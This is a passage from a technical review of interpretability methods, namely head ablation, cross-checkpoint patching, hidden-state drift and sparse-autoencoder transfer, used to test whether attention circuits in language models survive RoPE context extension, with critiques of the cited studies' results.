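Huang found the faulty version in existing code. In a paired comparison, it could make a circuit look stable because it would remove the same slice of the layer's output from both checkpoints.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of damage. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic prompts. A score of zero can't fall further, and near 100% a model can lose a lot of confidence without changing its answer. Log-probability changes in both cases. This matters for short prompts, where both checkpoints may answer almost everything correctly.

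Ablating random sets of heads shows how much damage to expect from removing that many heads. In Huang's experiment, ablating the five strongest heads reduced performance by 0.412 nats on prompts not used to choose them. Ablating random sets of five reduced it by 0.029 on average, and random sets from the same layers reduced it by 0.051. None of the 1,000 random sets did as much damage as the chosen five.

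Ablating the same five heads also worsened performance on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats. Copying was hurt more than arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly larger than chance would produce (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). A paired ablation therefore also needs an unrelated task, to show whether the heads matter specifically for the circuit's behaviour.

Random sets are even more important on small benchmarks, because without them it is hard to know whether a large change in score means anything. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed roughly five to ten heads at a time in models trained for step-by-step reasoning. Removing the reasoning heads from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a 30-problem mathematics contest from 30.0 to 26.6, a difference of one problem. The equivalent ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model raised the score from 40.0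 to 53.3.

The last step is to repeat the test across lengths, which can reverse the conclusion. In *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that rely on different RoPE pairs at different distances. They used a Llama model extended with SelfExtend, which reuses position values from the trained range and needs no further training. They masked the top 5% of these heads and tested the model on HotpotQA, a question-answering task that requires combining facts.

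| Length of text (tokens) | No masking | Top 5% masked | Random 5% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,000 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 41.9 | 16.2 | 39.7 |
| Over 8,000 | 40.2 | 7.9 | 37.0 |

These heads look no more important than random ones on the shortest texts, but the model can barely do the task without them on the longest. This pattern depends on the extension method. In a model extended with CLEX, masking the top 5% changed the HotpotQA scores by less than two points at every length. Hong and colleagues masked heads only in extended models, so the table shows the effect of text length but can't show what extension changed.

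### Zeroing a head or averaging it

Researchers also have to choose whether to replace the head's output with zero or with its mean over a set of reference prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever is constant.

Suppose a head's output is always 5 plus a signal of +1 or −1. Mean ablation removes the signal and leaves the 5. Zero ablation removes both, so later layers that normally receive about 5 receive an input that never occurred in training. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), even zeroing an irrelevant part can disrupt later parts that matter. In its experiments, circuits had to include more parts to perform well under zero ablation.

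Zero ablation is a particular problem when comparing checkpoints. If further training moves the constant part of a head's output from 5 to 8 and leaves the signal alone, zero ablation will probably do more damage in the extended checkpoint, and the head will seem to have become more important. Mean ablation avoids this if the researcher computes a separate average for each checkpoint. Using the base checkpoint's average in both would put a 5 where the extended checkpoint's later layers normally receive an 8.

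Prompt length also complicates the averages. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position, so ablating a head at position 3,000 requires reference prompts at least that long. The paper does not ablate the first position, because it often serves as an attention sink.

Mean ablation can also miss a real effect. If the needle always sits at token 500, the average output may still encode its location, and the ablation won't remove that information. Varying the needle's position across prompts solves this. Resample ablation is another option. It replaces the head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice, since the model itself produces every inserted value.

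### How backup heads hide a loss

*The Hydra Effect* mainly covers how models compensate for an ablation, as GPT-2 small did when its backup name movers took over from the ablated ones. Backup heads are a bigger problem in a paired ablation than in a single one, because context extension may have changed them too.

If ablating a circuit raises the loss by 2 nats in the base checkpoint and by 0.5 in the extended one, the extended model may rely less on the circuit's heads. Or it may use them exactly as before but have stronger backups, which take over only when the originals are missing. In that case, the original claim about how the model does the task is still true.

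The researcher can tell these cases apart by preventing the backup heads from compensating. This involves running the intact model, recording the outputs of all later heads outside the circuit, and holding those heads at the recorded values during the ablation. If the ablation now raises the loss by 2 nats in both checkpoints, the original heads contribute as much as before, and the backup has changed. The circuit's own later heads must remain free to change, because part of their function is to transmit the effect of the ablation.

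Heads that the detector missed can have a similar effect. Bayram masked all 87 detected retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, and the share of hidden passphrases the model could repeat fell from 100% to 0%. Masking 87 random heads from outside the list changed nothing. Qwen2.5-7B, however, still repeated 58% of the passphrases with all 58 of its detected heads masked. Other heads must have been retrieving those passphrases, either as backups or all along.

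How much an experiment reduces recall depends heavily on the share of retrieval heads it covers. When Bayram disabled a few dimensions in 31% of Mistral-7B's retrieval heads, recall fell by 0.005, compared with 0.225 for 62% of the heads and 0.69 for all of them. If extension adds retrieval heads, the base checkpoint's list will cover a smaller share of them, so ablating the heads on that list may do less damage even if every original head works as before. The ablation is therefore worth running on both checkpoints with the base checkpoint's list, and then again with each checkpoint's own list.

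### Patching one model's heads into another

Ablation shows how much a model depends on a head but gives little evidence about whether the head still passes on the same information. Cross-model patching tests this more directly by running two checkpoints on the same prompt and replacing some heads' outputs in one run with the outputs of the same heads in the other.

The most relevant example comes from Zhao and colleagues, who adapted the method Prakash and colleagues used to study entity tracking. They extended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by raising the RoPE base and fine-tuning on one task at a time. Each task had only 400 to 1,400 examples, and in the main experiments they trained only the attention heads. This training was much narrower than a typical context extension, which uses billions of tokens of mixed text.

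There were three tasks:

- MDQA: answer a question when only one paragraph in the context contains the answer.
- MuSiQue: answer a question by linking facts from three different documents.
- SummHay citation: find the two documents that support a statement.

For each task, they trained some copies of the model on real data and others on synthetic data. The synthetic sets differed in how natural the key facts and the surrounding text were. The most artificial, called symbolic, contained no natural language. In the symbolic version of MDQA, for example, the model had to look up keys in a dictionary of random strings.

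#### The heads each model used

Zhao and colleagues counted every head with a retrieval score above zero, a much looser threshold than the usual 0.1. On MuSiQue, the Llama model trained on real data had 129 such heads and an F1 score of 0.45 (F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1). A model trained on fairly realistic synthetic data had 112 heads and scored 0.41.

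The main text reports 74 heads and an F1 of 0.33 for a third model, which it describes as trained on symbolic data. The appendix lists 100 heads for the symbolic model and 74 for a model trained on template sentences with made-up names and repeated filler. The appendix is probably right, because the main text's overlap for the 74 heads also matches the template model.

Most of the heads found in the synthetic-data models (76% of the 112 and 82% of the 74) were also on the real-data model's list. But the researchers scored each model on its own kind of data, so some of the difference between the lists may come from the test texts rather than the training.

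#### What patching changed

To test whether the shared heads worked equally well, Zhao and colleagues ran the real-data model on a test question and saved the outputs of selected heads, before the output projection. They then ran a synthetic-data model on the same question and inserted the saved outputs at every input token. The model generated its answer without further patching.

They patched three groups of equal size: heads on both models' lists, heads only on the real-data model's list, and random heads. The table gives F1 scores for some of the best and worst results.

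| Patched model | No patch | Shared heads | Real-only heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MDQA, symbolic | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Llama, MDQA, made-up names and filler | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama, MDQA, real names and filler | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Llama, MuSiQue, made-up names in natural text | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Llama, SummHay, simplified facts in varied text | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
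| Mistral, MDQA, symbolic | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Llama with all modules trained, MDQA, symbolic | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Symbolic training had raised the model's MDQA score only from 0.45 to 0.48. Patching 71 of its 1,024 heads then raised it to 0.73 (top row), about three quarters of the way to the real-data model's 0.82. Patching random heads instead made almost no difference.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can have the right heads and still use them badly. They suggest that training on synthetic data changes the inputs the heads receive from earlier parts of the network, so the heads learn to work with those inputs and fail on the ones that real text produces.

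The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. A patched output depends on both the inputs the head received in the real-data model and what the head did with them, and fine-tuning had also changed the heads' weights. Copying the heads' weights across instead of their outputs would help separate the two. If the copied heads still performed badly, their inputs would be the more likely cause.

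The other rows make the finding less certain. Patching shared heads beat patching random heads in 13 of the 17 comparisons on the main Llama models, which is decent evidence that these heads matter. But in four of the 17, the model did worse with shared heads patched than with no patching. When the researchers trained all of Llama's modules rather than only its attention heads, patching the shared heads of the symbolic MDQA model lowered its score from 0.46 to 0.33. Ordinary context extension trains all the modules, so this setup is closer to it.

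The Mistral failure probably has a different cause. Patching any of the three groups of heads, including the random heads, lowered the score from 0.15 to 0.02 or below. This suggests that the two models had drifted so far apart that the patched model couldn't use the other's outputs. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence about a circuit unless random heads can be patched without lowering the score.

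#### From the base checkpoint to the extended one

Zhao and colleagues patched between two extended models, not from a base checkpoint into its extended version. Their results therefore show how training data affect retrieval heads during extension, but not what extension does to a circuit that already existed.

The same method would work for that question, but the test would be whether the swap harms performance. On short prompts both checkpoints can usually do the task, so there may be no poor score to repair. If the circuit's heads still pass on the same information in the same form, replacing their outputs in the extended checkpoint with those from the base checkpoint should barely reduce performance, and so should the reverse swap. A drop much larger than the one from swapping random heads would mean that the information, or the way later layers read it, has changed.

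Like the paired ablation, this swap makes sense only inside the base checkpoint's trained window.

### Heads that change while their weights stay fixed

Better evidence that a head's inputs can change its behaviour comes from a real extension from short context. Tokui and colleagues trained models of 0.6 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens at a context length of 4,096, then on another 8 billion tokens at 262,144. Their three designs divide the same number of attention parameters into 16 heads of 128 dimensions per layer, 8 of 256 or 4 of 512, and they trained each design three times.

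Only six layers in each model attend to the whole text, so the designs have 96, 48 and 24 heads that could retrieve from far away. The table shows how many of these heads scored at least 0.1, averaged over the three runs.

| Head width | Before extension | After extension | On both lists | After extension, projections frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
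| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 | 5.67 |

Across all nine runs, 51 of the 52 original retrieval heads were still retrieval heads afterwards. The narrowest design also gained three on average, mostly because of one run in which the count rose from 3 to 9. The original four heads make up only 57% of this design's later list, so ablating them in both checkpoints would run into the coverage problem.

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-context training with the query, key, value and output projections of every attention layer frozen. These matrices determine how a head selects tokens and what it copies from them. The embeddings, the normalisation parameters and the MLPs (the layers between the attention layers) could still change.

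The narrowest design gained as many retrieval heads when its projections were frozen as when they were trained. They were also nearly the same heads, as 60 of the 65 found after full training also passed the threshold after frozen training. So a head can start retrieving, at least by this score, without any change to its own projection matrices. Comparing a head's weights before and after extension could miss such a change.

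However, each frozen head still had trainable gains that scale the individual dimensions of its queries and keys. A change in these gains could strengthen some matches and weaken others, so different inputs may not be the full explanation. Freezing the gains too would settle whether they contributed.

The frozen models with wider heads also got better at using long texts. Tokui and colleagues tested the models on RULER, a long-context benchmark, at seven lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. After extension, the average score changed by −0.01 points for heads of 128 dimensions, +3.97 for 256 and +7.35 for 512. Training the projections as well added about two points in every design (2.19, 1.85 and 2.32). The researchers conclude that wider heads help the rest of the network adapt, rather than making the attention weights easier to improve.

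That pattern depends on the baseline. For the models before extension, they multiplied attention scores by a factor that grows with position and reaches about 1.5 at the longest length, which helps an untrained model cope with long text. The run-by-run scores imply that, without this scaling, the gains from frozen training are about 10, 16 and 15 points. The two designs with wider heads still do better than the narrowest, but are about equal to each other.

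The individual runs also varied a lot. The −0.01 for the narrowest design is the average of one gain of 7.1 points and two losses of 5.1 and 2.0 points. With three runs of a small model, the exact ordering by width is uncertain.

These results may not carry over to a typical extension. The models used an unusual form of RoPE whose base stayed the same throughout, so the heads never had to adjust to slower rotations. Tokui and colleagues also did not ablate any heads, so their results show that the original heads keep retrieving after extension, but not that the model depends on them as much as before.

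### The slowly rotating dimensions

Changing the RoPE base would test retrieval heads in a way that Tokui and colleagues' models did not. A higher base slows the slowest-rotating dimension pairs most, so its effect on a head depends heavily on which pairs the head uses.

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, gave three models a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. In each retrieval head, they masked either the 32 fastest-rotating or the 32 slowest-rotating of its 128 dimensions.

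| Model | Accuracy, no masking | Fastest 32 masked | Slowest 32 masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.09 | 53.39 | 15.18 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 56.66 | 56.90 | 36.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.72 | 56.53 | 0.58 |

This fits how rotation works, because only a pair of dimensions that hardly rotates between a distant document and the question can reliably add to the attention score for a match. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) uses the same reasoning to pick out relevant tokens with little compute, using only a head's slowly rotating dimensions.

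In Llama, the effect of masking the 16 slowest dimensions depended on how far the answer was from the question. Accuracy fell from 60.49 to 13.82 when the answer was in the first document, the farthest from the question, but rose slightly, from 48.59 to 51.98, when it was in the last. OLMo showed a similar but milder pattern. Qwen lost about 40 points wherever the answer was, so its slow dimensions also matter at short distances.

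Bayram's replication masked random dimensions for comparison, which Chiang and Yogatama had not done. It used the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B and 200 texts of about 4,096 tokens, each containing a hidden passphrase. The figures are the share of passphrases the model repeated correctly.

| Dimensions zeroed per head (of 128) | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
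| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing 32 dimensions reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing random dimensions reduced it only to 0.98. Bayram also zeroed the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads from the same layers, and this had no effect on recall. The damage therefore depends on both which heads and which dimensions are zeroed.

Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in the retrieval heads raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9% in OLMo but by 10% in Qwen2.5-7B, so in Qwen those dimensions affect more than retrieval. Bayram found that recall dropped in all five models tested, but the size of the drop varied with how many retrieval heads the patch covered and how the detector had chosen them.

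These results make retrieval heads an obvious place to look for effects of a new RoPE base. Retrieval depends most on the 32 slowest dimensions, which form 16 pairs, and changing the base can alter how far these pairs turn. With OLMo-2's base of 500,000, none of them turns by more than 0.22 radians over 4,096 tokens. With a base of 10,000, the fastest would turn by 4.1 radians, more than half a circle.

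Both studies masked dimensions only in finished models, each with a single RoPE base, so they never measured the damage before and after a change of base. Zeroing a pair of dimensions also removes its contribution to the attention score, whereas slowing its rotation changes only the angle, which may well increase the contribution from a distant match. The experiments show where retrieval heads are sensitive, but not whether a new base would help or harm a given circuit.

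Hong and colleagues made the closest comparison of models before and after context extension. They recorded which RoPE pairs contributed most to attention scores in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and versions of both extended to 64,000 tokens with YaRN, and saw no significant change in the overall distribution. This is some evidence that fast and slow pairs keep their separate roles after extension, but they averaged over the heads in each layer, which could easily have hidden a shift in a few retrieval heads.

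A direct test would zero the same slow dimensions on the same short prompts in three models: the base checkpoint, the base checkpoint with the new RoPE base but no further training, and the extended checkpoint. Comparing the three would separate the effect of the new rotations from that of the further training.

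## Measuring how far short-text processing drifts

Ablation and patching test one circuit at a time. A broader check is to run the base and extended checkpoints on the same short text and measure drift, meaning how much their internal activity differs. If the extended model processed short text exactly as the base model did, every circuit found on short prompts would survive on those prompts.

### Two measures and what they found

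Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongReD*, used two measures. The first compares hidden states, the vectors that a layer outputs for each token. If h_t is the hidden state at position t in the original model and h′_t is the one in the changed model, then over T tokens

similarity = (1/T) · Σ_t cos(h_t, h′_t)

A value of 1 means that every vector points in the same direction as before. The second measure compares how a head divides its attention. If a_tj is the weight that token t gives to token j, then

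attention divergence = (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_j a_tj · log(a_tj / a′_tj)

which is zero when the two patterns are identical.

Dong and colleagues raised the RoPE base of Llama-3-8B, which has a window of 8,192 tokens, and trained it on 1 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000 or 128,000. They also tested a public version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct extended to 262,000 tokens. They measured each model on 1,000 samples of 8,192 tokens, once with the new base and the old weights and once after training.

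| Extended to | New RoPE base | Similarity, untrained | Similarity, trained | Divergence, untrained (×10⁻⁵) | Divergence, trained (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 20 million | 0.92 | 0.95 | 3.51 | 1.51 |
| 128,000 | 100 million | 0.83 | 0.94 | 6.74 | 1.68 |
| 262,000 (Instruct) | 280 million | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.75 | 2.50 |

A higher base caused more drift, and training then recovered about 40% to 65% of the lost similarity. Ordinary next-token training does not reward a return to the old hidden states, so the recovery is decent evidence that the extended model goes back to much of its old processing.

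The divergence figures look far too small for a similarity of 0.92. The researchers may have averaged over all 8,192 attended positions as well as over the attending tokens. If so, the first figure would be about 0.29 nats per token, which is a substantial change. The rows can be compared with each other either way.

It is also hard to say whether a cosine similarity of 0.95 is high, because hidden states from unrelated texts can have a high similarity if they share a large constant component. A control model trained further on short text alone would give a baseline.

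### Changing positions without training

The untrained columns isolate the effect of the new rotations, which is clear on text that fits in the old window. In contrast, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, concluded that YaRN and raising the RoPE base from 10,000 to 1 million both leave attention within the original window unaffected. They compared attention in Llama-2-7B with and without each extension method on texts of 2,048 tokens, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the measure above. The divergence was 0.05 for YaRN and 0.06 for the raised base, but 1.29 for position interpolation.

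The ordering makes sense, since position interpolation is the only one of the three that slows the fastest pairs. But Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.69 in nats, so these figures must be on some other scale, which makes "almost zero" hard to interpret. It is also unclear from the paper whether the models had some fine-tuning at the original length.

The bigger problem is that Zhong and colleagues compared mean attention distributions. If one head moves its attention from token A to token B while another moves from B to A, the mean stays the same even though both heads have changed. Their texts were also a quarter as long as those of Dong and colleagues, so the slow pairs had less distance over which to diverge. The two results are therefore compatible, and Dong and colleagues' result is more relevant to circuits.

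Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, reports much greater damage. Bento used YaRN to extend Mistral-7B's context fourfold without training, then measured perplexity inside the model's original window. A second version applied the new positions only to the half of the heads whose query and key weights make them most sensitive to position.

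| Heads with YaRN | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| Most position-sensitive half | 12.92 | 130.34 |

At 512 tokens, changing all the heads adds 0.93 nats of loss per token, and changing half of them, chosen by their sensitivity to position, adds 0.53, or 57% as much. Changing any half of the heads might have added about as much loss. Bento did not test a random half or the other half, so the result doesn't show that choosing heads by their sensitivity to position helps.

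Bento calls the experiment a preliminary proof of concept, and it covers one model. The perplexity of 163 is also suspicious. Bento attributes it to testing near the context limit, but the unmodified model scores 5.44 at the same length. In Gelberg and colleagues' experiments, untrained YaRN kept perplexity steady even at twice the trained length. An error in the settings could explain the difference, so these figures need replication before anyone treats them as YaRN's normal effect.

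Short-text processing probably drifts more in some heads than in others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdaRoPE* that applying the same scaling to every head makes previous-token heads attend too far back. The rotation arithmetic supports this for position interpolation, but much less for YaRN, which leaves the fastest-rotating pairs unchanged. Their point about attention strength applies more widely. In Llama-3-8B, they found one head that effectively attends to only one or two tokens at any text length, and another that spreads its attention over hundreds. YaRN's sharpening can hardly change the first head but could noticeably narrow the second head's attention.

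### Drift, forgetting and lost performance

Dong and colleagues next tested whether models that drift further also do worse on short text. They collected 15 extended versions of Llama-3-8B and its Instruct model. For each version, they measured its similarity to its original and the share of the original's score it kept on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The most similar version (0.946) kept 96% of the score, while the least similar (0.856), whose RoPE base was an extreme 5 × 10²⁰, kept 87%. Across the 15 models, the two measures correlated at about 0.95.

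This doesn't show that drift caused the losses, because more aggressive extensions could have produced both. Similarity is also an imprecise predictor of how much of its score any single model keeps. One version with a similarity of 0.901 kept 88% of its score, while another at 0.908 kept 92%.

The second cause they propose is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data weakens old abilities. They tested one run at successive checkpoints on four short-text benchmarks. Scores recovered over roughly the first 32 steps (about 65 million tokens), then gradually fell. Replacing half of the long training texts with short ones reduced the decline more on some benchmarks than on others. The score on a test of physical common sense rose from 74.1 to 78.2, slightly above the original model's 78.0, while the score on a coding test rose only from 14.0 to 16.5, far below the original 34.8.

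The early recovery and later decline suggest two processes, but the similarity measure can't separate them. A trained model's similarity of 0.95 reflects both what remains of the original disturbance and any change the training added. Dong and colleagues tracked benchmark scores by training step, but not similarity. If similarity kept rising while benchmark scores fell, forgetting would be a separate problem from drift as they measure it.

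The length of the training texts seems to matter as well as the amount of training. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) extended a 259-million-parameter model from 512 tokens to several longer windows, training on 2.5 billion tokens each time. It reports that short-task scores peaked at a fairly short window and then declined.

These losses may be smaller in commercial models. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work using more than 100 billion tokens found some short-text abilities unharmed or improved. That work doesn't show whether the internal drift was smaller too.

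### What distillation restored

LongReD also proposes a remedy of the same name. Alongside ordinary training on long texts, the extended model learns to reproduce the original model's hidden states on texts of 1,024 tokens. In most runs it matched them at six layers, chosen mainly because their attention had changed most. In a third task, the extended model reads a short text whose position numbers skip ahead, as if the text were spread across a long one, and learns to match the original model's final layer on the same text with normal numbering.

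The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B extended to 32,000 tokens. The mixed-length model trained on the same data as LongReD but without distillation.

| Benchmarks | Original | Long text only | Mixed lengths | LongReD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 68.2 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Coding | 41.2 | 29.3 | 27.4 | 39.9 |
| Mathematics | 30.1 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 31.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 63.8 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 62.8 |
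| Common sense | 72.5 | 69.8 | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| Short-text average | 55.2 | 51.0 | 45.9 | 54.9 |
| RULER (long text) | – | 82.8 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

LongReD kept 99.4% of the original model's short-text average, compared with 92.5% for training on long text alone. The average for mixed-length training is misleadingly low because scores on two reading tests fell sharply, one of them from 72.1 to 0.9, possibly because the model stopped answering in the expected form. Scores on two other reading tests barely changed. Without reading comprehension, the averages are 53.0 for the original model, 52.9 for LongReD, 48.7 for mixed-length training and 48.5 for training on long text alone. About three quarters of LongReD's remaining advantage over mixed-length training comes from coding.

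LongReD was a less complete remedy for Mistral-7B at 128,000 tokens. The model's short-text average fell from 51.1 to 40.7 with long-text training, and the better version of LongReD brought it back to 47.7.

The most informative result for circuits comes from a variant in which Dong and colleagues matched only the last layer on short texts. The short-text average was 54.6, almost the same as when they matched six layers. A model can therefore recover its scores without direct pressure to restore its middle layers, where much of a circuit may sit. They report no similarity figures for the distilled models, so it is unknown whether the old processing came back along with the scores.

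### Attention and MLPs measured separately

Drift in the hidden states combines changes in attention with changes in the MLPs. Dong and colleagues also trained a version of the 32,000-token model by updating only the attention weights. It averaged 53.8 on short text, compared with 51.0 when all the weights were trained, and scored 85.9 on RULER, compared with 82.8. Most of the short-text gain was in coding. Training the other weights seems to have reduced short-text performance without improving long-text performance, at least in a run of this size.

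Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, separated the two parts by swapping weights between models. They fine-tuned one copy of a Llama-3-8B model, already extended to 512,000 tokens, on short conversations and another on long question-answering data. They then swapped all the attention weights between the two copies and tested the four combinations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

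| | Other weights from the short-data model | Other weights from the long-data model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the short-data model | 54.7 | 65.2 |
| Attention from the long-data model | 67.8 | 68.8 |

Long-context fine-tuning does improve attention, as Zheng and colleagues conclude, but the overall improvement can't be assigned to attention alone. The attention weights produce most of the gain on their own, and so do the other weights, as the top row shows.

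They also swapped the MLPs between the two models and asked for the capitals of countries. The long-data MLPs raised the short-data model's accuracy from 90.6% to 92.9%, and the reverse swap lowered the long-data model's accuracy from 92.5% to 90.6%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 254 questions, so the changes would be six and five questions.

The retrieval heads were largely the same in both models, though their scores were generally higher after long-data fine-tuning. Both models were already extended, and the datasets differed in content as well as length, so the study doesn't measure the drift caused by context extension. The same swap would work between a base checkpoint and its extended version, as long as the RoPE settings were swapped along with the attention weights.

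### Why drift can't settle a circuit claim

*Short Data, Long Context* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a model's queries before and after context extension. The 1.1-billion-parameter model learned from a larger model's outputs, first at 2,048 tokens with a RoPE base of 10,000 and then at 128,000 tokens with a base of 500,000. On the same text, the queries changed most in the slowly rotating dimensions, and the change did not grow at later positions.

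This fits the idea that extension mainly adjusts long-range matching, but the comparison used a single repeated text and no ablations. It also covered only queries, which can change completely without affecting attention.

If a head has a query of (2, 0) and two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products without the usual scaling are 2 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the two values are 10 and 0, the head outputs 8.8.

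Now suppose further training rotates the query and both keys by 90 degrees. The query becomes (0, 2) and the keys become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The dot products are still 2 and 0, so the head still outputs 8.8, although the cosine similarity between the old and new query is zero. If the two numbers form one RoPE pair, the rotation leaves the dot products unchanged at every distance, because it is the same for query and key and cancels out. Bento describes the general version, in which the query and key weights can also be scaled, one set up and the other down. Hidden states can also rotate without changing the output if the weights that read them rotate too, so drift is not sufficient to break a circuit.

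A circuit can also break when average similarity shows little drift. Suppose a hidden state is (10, 1), and a circuit reads only the second number, where +1 means that a name has occurred before and −1 means that it hasn't. If the state becomes (10, −1) after extension, the circuit gets the opposite signal. Yet the cosine similarity between the two states is 99/101, or 0.98, which is higher than any figure Dong and colleagues report for a trained model. If this happens at one token in a 20-token prompt and nothing else changes, the average similarity is 0.999.

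Averaging attention divergence over heads hides changes in the same way. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so a change of 1 nat in a single head raises the model's average by only 0.001 nats.

A measure specific to the circuit would avoid both mistakes. For each prompt, one can compute the number that the circuit's next head reads from each checkpoint's hidden state, using that checkpoint's own weights. A harmless rotation leaves this number the same, while the flipped signal changes it from 1 to −1.

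## Reusing sparse autoencoders on the extended model

Researchers can compare what a head reads in each checkpoint only if they already know which signal to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help find such signals because it splits each hidden state into features that people can often interpret. Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of compute, much of which could be saved if those trained on the base checkpoint still worked after context extension. Testing whether they do also provides evidence about what extension changed.

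### How an SAE works

An SAE takes a single hidden state x and computes

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The first line computes how active each feature is, and σ sets most of these activations to zero. The second line rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the directions of the active features, which are the columns of W_dec, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and constants so that x̂ comes close to x with few active features.

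*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents SAEs of this kind trained on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's hidden states each have 4,096 numbers. The smaller SAEs have about 32,000 features, of which about 50 are active at a typical token.

The choice of activation function σ affects what a transfer test can show. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k most active features at every token. The number of active features therefore can't change, and a poor fit shows up only as reconstruction error. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) keeps every feature above a learned threshold, so a poor fit can also change the number of active features. He and colleagues trained with TopK and then switched to a threshold that keeps 50 features on average.

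Researchers usually report three measures:

- Unexplained variance: the squared reconstruction error, divided by the error from always predicting the average hidden state. Zero is perfect.
- Active features: the average number of non-zero features per token.
- Added loss: the rise in the model's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the real hidden state.

### The transfer test

The test is to run the base checkpoint's SAE, unchanged, on both checkpoints with the same short texts. If unexplained variance is 0.20 on the base checkpoint and 0.26 on the extended one, the extended model may have new features that the SAE lacks, or its hidden states may be harder for any SAE to reconstruct.

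To distinguish these cases, the researcher can train a new SAE on the extended checkpoint as a control, with the same size, settings and training text as the old one. If the new SAE leaves 0.25 unexplained, reusing the old one adds only 0.01. If it leaves 0.20, the old SAE misses something that the new one captures. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses this kind of control for models with some of their weights removed.

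The new SAE is a benchmark for how well the old one reconstructs activations, but comparing their features would exaggerate how much the model changed, because two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts can learn largely different features. Training a single crosscoder on both checkpoints at once can avoid this problem.

A failed transfer is also ambiguous. If extension made every hidden state 10% longer without changing its direction, more features would pass their thresholds even though the hidden states encoded the same content. Rescaling them to their old average length would fix this. A rotation of the hidden states is harder to correct, and it could ruin the reconstruction while every circuit still worked.

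In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) between the hidden states of models of different sizes and used it to transfer SAE weights. The same method could align two checkpoints before the test. But a map flexible enough to undo a rotation can also undo a reversed signal that breaks a circuit, so a good result is weaker evidence with alignment than without it.

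When an SAE trained on short text from the base checkpoint runs on a 32,000-token document in the extended checkpoint, both the model and the text length have changed. The two changes need separate tests, as they do for ablations. Existing studies have tested each change, but in other settings.

### Longer text in the same model

He et al. trained their SAEs on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then ran them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens from L-Eval, a long-context benchmark. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features had risen from 50 to 55.

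This is a small loss for an eightfold increase in length, and some of it may come from a change in content, since the L-Eval documents came from a different source than the training text. Comparing the beginning and end of the same documents would better isolate the effect of length. He and colleagues describe the error as levelling off at around 8,192 tokens, but their documents also end there.

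The result is encouraging for using SAEs on longer inputs, but it isn't evidence about context extension, because Llama-3.1-8B already had a long context window and its weights and rotations didn't change.

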